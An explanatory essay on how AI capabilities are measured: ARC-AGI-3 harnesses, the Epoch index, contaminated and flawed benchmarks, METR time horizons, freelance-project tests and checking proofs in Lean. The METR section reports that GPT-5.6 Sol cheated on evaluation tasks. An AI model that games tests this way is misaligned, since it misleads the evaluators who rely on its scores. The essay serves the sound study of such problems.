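| ARC-AGI-2 | Below 10% (March 2025) | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025); 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 88% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026); 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
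| Humanity's Last Exam | Below 10% (January 2025) | 41.0% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, December 2025); 53.3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |

These figures vary in reliability. The December 2025 scores are the companies' own claims, which Buntz (2025) collected in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* before anyone had verified them. Astra's FrontierMath score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI ran the June test itself, with the same harness for every model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. FrontierMath's launch score, which QbitAI reported in September 2026, was for the original problems, while the later scores are for a corrected set. The overall pace is still clear, since models went from near failure to 90% or more on three of the four benchmarks within about a year and a half. On the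 fourth, Humanity's Last Exam, the June score was well short of that at 53.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

The percentage scores are less useful for comparing models with people than they appear. Most adults could not solve a single Tier 4 problem, so models passed the typical person on that benchmark as soon as they solved a few. It is much harder to judge whether they have passed the best mathematicians, because no mathematician works at that level in every field the problems cover. ARC-AGI-3 allows a more direct comparison because its designers chose games that ordinary people can finish.

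### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experiment, then plan a route to the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge of the world helps little. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private.

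To set the human baseline for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation invited 486 members of the public to 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

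The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system's score for a level is the baseline divided by the system's number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 20 actions and a system takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. If it takes 80, it scores about 6%. Only moves in the game count as actions; reasoning does not. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game of five levels, a system that matches the baseline on the first three and fails the others scores 40%.

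A low score can therefore mean that a system solved most levels slowly or that it solved very few. The scoring is also strict for people. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but a typical player probably does not, because he gets nothing for a level he gives up on.

The human baseline has changed. At launch, it was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. That is a tougher standard than the median player. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at launch and 0.50% in the foundation's revised paper.

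Researchers disagree about what held the early models back. People see a picture, while a model may receive a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. The foundation thinks perception was not the obstacle, because a special harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. But the same harness left it at 0% on another. The experiment shows that a model could perceive one game well enough, but not whether perception was an obstacle in the others.

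### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The model keeps only the information that the harness passes on from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness passes on the notes in the model's visible reply but not its hidden reasoning, so the model has to work out again anything it did not write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to keep the hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories instead of discarding them.

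According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when effort was set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. The 99.9% score also cost less than the 62.7% score, at about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000.

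The dispute over harnesses began in July, when OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had held back GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores as 7.8% on the official harness and 38.3% on OpenAI's. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI claims only a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

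Chollet replied that a harness is unfair if someone built it for the benchmark or if it contains knowledge about the benchmark, but that general settings any customer can use are acceptable if the tester reports them and their cost. The Provider Adapter seems to meet this standard, since ARC Prize describes only ways of managing memory and no hints about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers have no access to the adapter. That is a good reason not to rank Astra's 99.9% against scores from the other harness. News reports did this when they compared it with Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did too. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

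The 99.9% figure is better for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so Astra beat a better-than-average group. These results contradict ARC Prize's expectation before launch that AI systems might solve the games only with much more trial and error than people need.

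People were still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, assuming it covered the 55 games set aside for testing commercial models. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, which most problems outside a test lack.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

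A single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. An early model and a somewhat better one will both score 0% on FrontierMath, and two strong models will both score nearly 100% on an easy test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to overcome this limit, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

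The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability increases. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1.

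| Model's ability | Easy test (difficulty 140) | Hard test (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

If one model took only the easy test and scored 73%, and another took only the hard test and scored 27%, the index would rate both at 150, because those are the scores expected from models of that ability. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, rather than deciding in advance how hard each test is. It uses models that took several of the same tests to link the rest.

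The scale has no natural human-level mark because it is built from the scores of models, not people. Epoch AI anchored it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *FAQ* explains that a value means nothing by itself and that the scale has no maximum. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167. Its lead over GPT-5 was therefore almost as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the score doesn't show how it compares with a person.

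Giving the tests to people wouldn't easily solve the problem. Suppose the easy test above is graduate chemistry and the hard one is a set of visual puzzles. Someone who scores 10% in chemistry and 90% on the puzzles would have an estimated ability of about 118 from the chemistry test and 182 from the puzzles. One number can't describe her ability, because the tests that are hard for models aren't always hard for people.

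Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number doesn't describe models perfectly. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The benchmarks also cover only some abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists five clusters: coding, mathematics, work as an agent, knowledge and writing. A model could therefore score higher on the index without getting better at other things, such as understanding what another person wants.

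### Leaked questions and practice on lookalikes

A model that saw the questions during training may recall the answers instead of working them out. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but a developer can still train the model on thousands of similar ones. The developer can have a model invent these questions, solve them and check the solutions, and then train it on the successful reasoning.

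The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the colours used in ARC puzzles, even though the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but not that it had seen the secret questions.

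Claude Opus 5 may be another case. Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

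In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, rebuilt its index with a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. These models may have been trained on the old questions, or they may be worse at ambiguous tasks. We can't tell which from the drop because the new index added secrecy and ambiguity at the same time.

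### Faulty answer keys

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to repair a fault in a real program and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that repaired every fault correctly might score only about 84%.

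A higher score could even be a sign of memorisation, since a model that has memorised the expected solution can pass a faulty test. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The best models had already scored about 80% by December 2025, so later gains were hard to interpret. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Epoch's own benchmark, FrontierMath, had also needed repairs, and its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

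### Unrepresentative people

A human baseline can mislead because of who took part or who gave up. Suppose 100 people start a test, 30 quit, and the rest average 80%. If those who quit would have done just as well, the average for all 100 is 80%, but if they would have scored zero, it is 56%. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people on the first ARC benchmark, handles this by giving an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate.

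Some human samples are also small and unusual. According to *VISTA* (2026), the human baseline for Baby Vision, a test of visual skills, comes from 16 adults who all have at least a bachelor's degree. By contrast, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports 407 participants with a wide range of experience in puzzles and programming.

Comparisons also depend on what researchers ask people to do. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded 64 people explaining their reasoning as they played ARC-AGI-3. The researchers told them that detailed explanations mattered more than speed, and the 144 successful games averaged about 950 actions each. The recordings are useful for studying how people learn, but would be a poor standard for measuring efficiency.

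### Tests that are too easy or too easy to mark

Once models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer distinguish them, and a single faulty question can decide which one is ahead. Developers then move to newer tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* featured Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, on which Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a substitute model took over. Including those nine tasks could change Fable's score by several points.

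Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark, because human markers are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Reinforcement learning works best on the same tasks, since it needs a reliable score. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well where they know enough about a field and their answers can be checked exactly. Benchmarks therefore tend to measure the abilities that are easiest to train. The firm could test automatically whether its agent adds up invoices correctly, but not whether it was wise to keep a supplier who delivers late and charges little. A high score on tasks like adding up invoices is weak evidence that the agent makes good decisions about suppliers.

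### Abilities that remain weak or poorly tested

Current systems still make things up. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a hallucination rate of 55% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. This means that when the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 55% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know.

Current systems are also inconsistent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra attempted each question on a financial analysis test five times and was right all five times on 62.5% of the questions. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would answer about 91% correctly on a single attempt. Even at that rate, a firm that relied on the agent every day would keep running into errors.

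AI systems are quickly getting better at controlling a physical body, though from a low level. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026 on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. A simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle, such as worn parts and slippery surfaces.

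Memory is harder to assess. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much a model depends on the software that preserves its reasoning, even within one game. The better score shows that this software works well over a single game, but not that the model could build up experience over months in a job. Burnell and colleagues found few good tests for some faculties, including social cognition, and a model's awareness that it is being tested could distort any test of how it treats people.

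ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. In all its earlier benchmarks, the designers knew the correct answer or a winning move in advance, which isn't possible in a test of real innovation.

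## How well do AI systems do long and paid work?

An accounts manager can't tell from a high benchmark score whether an agent could do a job that takes a bookkeeper all afternoon. METR measures how long tasks can get before AI systems stop completing them reliably. Other researchers give systems whole projects that clients once paid people to do, or study what programmers produce with AI. The results on paid projects are much less impressive than those on METR's tasks.

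### How METR measures a time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether each is solved.

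According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long tasks take people by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For example, if three people take one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. One slow person raises the geometric mean less than they would raise an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

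An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. Because of the logarithm, an increase from one hour to two counts the same as one from eight hours to 16. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is found the same way.

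METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds at 50% of tasks lasting 289 minutes and 80% of tasks lasting 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the whole logistic curve, on which every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. The odds fall from 4 to 1 as task length grows from 27 to 289 minutes, which is a factor of 10.7, or about 3.4 doublings. Each doubling therefore multiplies the odds by 4^(−1/3.4), or about two thirds.

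A 16-hour task takes 960 minutes, about 1.7 doublings above 289 minutes. The odds of success are (2/3)^1.7, or about 0.5 to 1, which is about one success in three attempts.

| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the reliability a firm requires makes a large difference to the time horizon. If the firm needed 95% reliability, the same curve would give a time horizon of under two minutes. That figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish time horizons for very high reliability, because it would need many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

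A commenter on the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* pointed out that the model had succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, where the curve predicts 53% to 63%, but on about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% time horizon was wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR has since adopted a larger set of tasks and corrected an error in how it fits the curve, so its current values are different.

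### What the number leaves out

An agent's five-hour time horizon describes how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task also has to be a connected piece of work. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people or agents could each solve one.

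A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and a model's chance on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore probably not have solved many more than two thirds of these tasks. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, five attempts per task would have solved about 97% of them.

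The tasks are also cleaner than most office work, since they come with full instructions and require no knowledge of a particular company. METR therefore compares the people who do them to new hires or freelancers. In METR's earlier research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when the scoring covered overall quality rather than only what a computer could check.

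### How quickly time horizons have grown

METR estimated early on that time horizons doubled about every seven months. More recent models have improved faster, but the doubling time depends on which models the calculation includes. Poleg's *Old/New* takes two of the figures below from METR's results file, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives the third, a tenfold increase per year. The last column shows what the time horizon would be if each rate continued for two years, starting from 16 hours.

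| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | About 188 days | 3.8 times | About 240 hours |
| Since 2023 | About 129 days | 7 times | About 810 hours |
| Recent models, according to the forum post | About 3.5 months | 10 times | About 1,600 hours |

These time horizons range from six to 40 weeks of work, at 40 hours a week. According to the forum post itself, the fastest rate would probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company can increase that share very quickly only while the share is small.

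METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It did not try a curve that levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, which it would need to estimate where growth levels off. The comparison is a good reason to describe past growth as exponential, but it is weak evidence that the growth will continue.

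Equal multiples of a time horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons thus overstates how much the models improved.

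### Why results above 16 hours are unreliable

On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its success rate is still above 50% where the data end, so METR has to extrapolate to estimate the task length at which it would fall to 50%.

When a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, small differences in that rate have large effects on its estimated time horizon. Suppose a new model's curve is as shallow as that of Opus 4.5. If it succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is about 32 hours. If it succeeds on 80%, the time horizon is about 171 hours. With ten tasks of that length, two extra successes could multiply the estimate by about five.

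Cheating makes METR's estimates more uncertain. METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to find runs in which a model cheated, but it still has to decide how to score them. In June 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust.

The lower figure may be too low because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The higher figure gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating could also make the model look too good, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. A time horizon for such a model is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how cheating was scored.

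### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

In November METR released new measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

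In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and said the poor results on open-ended work did not surprise him.

A computer can mark all of METR's original tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind. Time horizons in coding could therefore keep doubling while models improve much more slowly at deciding which problem to work on. However, the judgement of METR's own staff is a demanding standard, since they design such tests for a living.

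### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which measures how often an AI agent can do a whole freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

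The agent gets the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects. Given the chance variation in a sample that size, its long-run rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 20%, which is still far above 2.5%.

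Some of the gain came from better conditions rather than better models. The July agents had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The spending limit per project rose from $30 in the original tests to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. If Fable 5 had used its full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 on average, which is more than most of the freelancers charged. Any project it finished under budget would lower that figure.

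A figure of about 40%, attributed to Christiano in November 2026, is much higher than any of these results. It could refer to newer models, since the July results don't include GPT-6 Astra, but the figure is unconfirmed.

Many early failures were basic. In Scale AI's analysis of failed projects, 45.6% were of amateur quality and 35.7% were incomplete, such as videos that stopped too soon. The newer models make subtler mistakes. Fable 5's redesign of a client's engagement ring with a different stone looked much better than earlier models' versions, but the prongs were crudely rounded. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the picture did not match the malformed 3D model it had made.

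The Center for AI Safety tried having an AI system open the files and judge whether a client would accept them. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%. So at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted would have failed the human review. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect it to notice the fake bathroom picture, and current agents still do this badly.

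The index also casts doubt on using time horizons outside coding. Agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the time the projects had taken people increased. An agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a musician can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. Length is a useful guide to difficulty in METR's software tasks, but nobody can calculate a meaningful time horizon for this mixture of work.

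### Using a computer as an office worker does

Much office work consists of moving between programs that have no special connection for AI agents. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well agents can operate a computer for such work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its speed, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Including time spent on failures, Astra therefore needed about 55 minutes for each task it completed, compared with about 114 minutes for Sol.

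These are a company's figures for its own models, and they don't show how much human time each task saves. That depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes the accounts manager an hour, and she does it herself whenever the agent fails, which happens 27% of the time. If she can check the result in 10 minutes, she spends about 26 minutes per task on average and saves more than half her time. If checking takes 45 minutes, she spends about 61 minutes and would be better off without the agent. Both estimates assume she notices every failure.

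### How much faster work delivers

Studies of programmers show that gains from AI can shrink between an individual's work and a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. One explanation is that much of the extra code had little value to users. Another is that people only need so much software, so extra releases would mainly compete for the same downloads.

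When AI speeds up only part of a project, the whole project always speeds up by less than that part. If coding takes half of the time and becomes 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time. That is less than twice as fast, because testing, meetings and decisions take as long as before.

In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

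Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He writes that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted.

Naam's evidence is closer to real work than METR's, but its weakness is that employees choose which tasks to give an agent. If they hand over harder tasks as models improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. They may also avoid tasks they expect the agent to fail, which would make it look better than it is. The internal data are therefore better evidence of what agents contribute now than of how fast they are improving. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not published the same detail.

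### Why completing tasks is not the same as doing a job

An agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do a day's work for an experienced bookkeeper, who knows which supplier always sends a corrected invoice a week later and whom to phone when a payment goes missing. METR designs its tasks to require no such knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need direct contact with a client. In both cases, someone has already decided what needs doing and written it down, which can be a large part of the job.

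Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores on three such benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, to go with greater practical usefulness. But they conclude that even a very high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Narayanan likewise argued in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, because whether companies can use a system depends on more than its ability.

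AI agents can reduce the number of workers an employer needs even if they can't do any worker's whole job, so evidence that they can't doesn't show that jobs are safe. If agents did most of the routine entries, a firm with four bookkeepers might keep two to deal with suppliers and check the results. The firm could also redesign the work to suit agents, for example by requiring all suppliers to use the same electronic form.

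Such changes may come gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate how AI did on over 6,000 workplace tasks, and collected more than 60,000 evaluations. They found that abilities mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But they chose only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so their results don't cover work done on the phone or in a warehouse.

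To find out whether an agent could replace the bookkeeper, the firm would have to give it her whole job for several months, including disputes with suppliers and the year-end accounts. The firm would then have to compare the state of its books, and the hours other people spent helping, with the same measures from when she did the job. A short test could miss an error that auditors would find only at the end of the year.

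## How could people recognise an ability beyond their own?

The firm can compare an agent's year-end accounts with the bookkeeper's only if it has an auditor who can tell good accounts from bad ones. Telling them apart gets harder if the agent does the work better than any auditor. Written tests have the same limit, because somebody has to know the answers. Models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI used more research problems once its existing mathematics tests could no longer distinguish its models.

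People often recognise abilities they lack. A spectator who would lose to a chess champion in 20 moves can still see who won a game. People can also check a finished answer, wait to see whether an idea works in practice, or measure how a system affects others. Each of these methods works only in some fields.

### Contests with a clear winner

Chess uses a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's average score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, from the player's lead in rating points, *d*:

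expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. After each game, both players' ratings change to reflect the result, and they change more when the result is surprising. Someone can do this arithmetic without understanding any of the moves.

A short match is a poor measure of how much stronger the winner is. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, a score of 58%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 58 Elo points. But the result can be more reliable than expert opinion about the play. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, professional commentators thought one of its moves in the second game was a mistake, but AlphaGo won that game.

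If a program wins all 100 of its games against people, it might be 1,000 or 2,000 rating points ahead of them, and only games against other strong programs can narrow this down. A rating is also a poor guide to how a program will do against opponents with a new approach, such as the ordinary players who beat OpenAI's Dota 2 program.

In forecasting tournaments, people compete to predict events in politics, economics and technology. Entrants give probabilities, and the organisers score them when the outcomes are known. Under one common rule, the Brier score, a forecast of 80% receives 0.04 penalty points if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A judge can therefore rank forecasters on an election in a country she knows nothing about.

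On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. In February Metaculus (2026), which runs the tournament, had reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that it could pass them by mid-2027. The Cup is an open tournament rather than a match against those professionals, so the win doesn't show whether AI has passed them. In July, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on a separate set of questions.

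Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), which appeared before the September win, called such tournament results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Its writer works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he had no obvious reason to play the results down. He thinks AI forecasters' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A large enough team of people might match that.

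Profits are weaker evidence of skill than tournament results. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, multiplying the money about 55,000 times. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this. If a million people tried, about 18 could succeed by luck, and they would be the ones newspapers would write about. The same developer's firm did not finish in the top five in the Metaculus Cup.

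### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. Mathematical proofs are also often easier to check than to find, though checking a long one can take experts months. If a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer can check every step. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that translating a proof into such a form was extremely tedious until recently. AI systems now do it. People still have to confirm that the code states the theorem they care about and doesn't simply assume a difficult step.

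OpenAI used Lean to check its most famous claim, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an unreleased model proved that such a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The successful group of about 10,000 agents took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

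A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code and the written paper contain different arguments. In one lemma, for example, the paper's estimate uses four extra derivatives of a function and the code's uses five, which makes the code's version weaker. They accept that the code supports the theorem, but point out that Lean has not checked the written proof. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

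They demonstrate the problem using the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at *x* = 0, whereas *p*(0) is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, Astra wrote a correct proof using the right factors. Lean accepted it, and a reader who saw only that result might have thought the false proof was correct.

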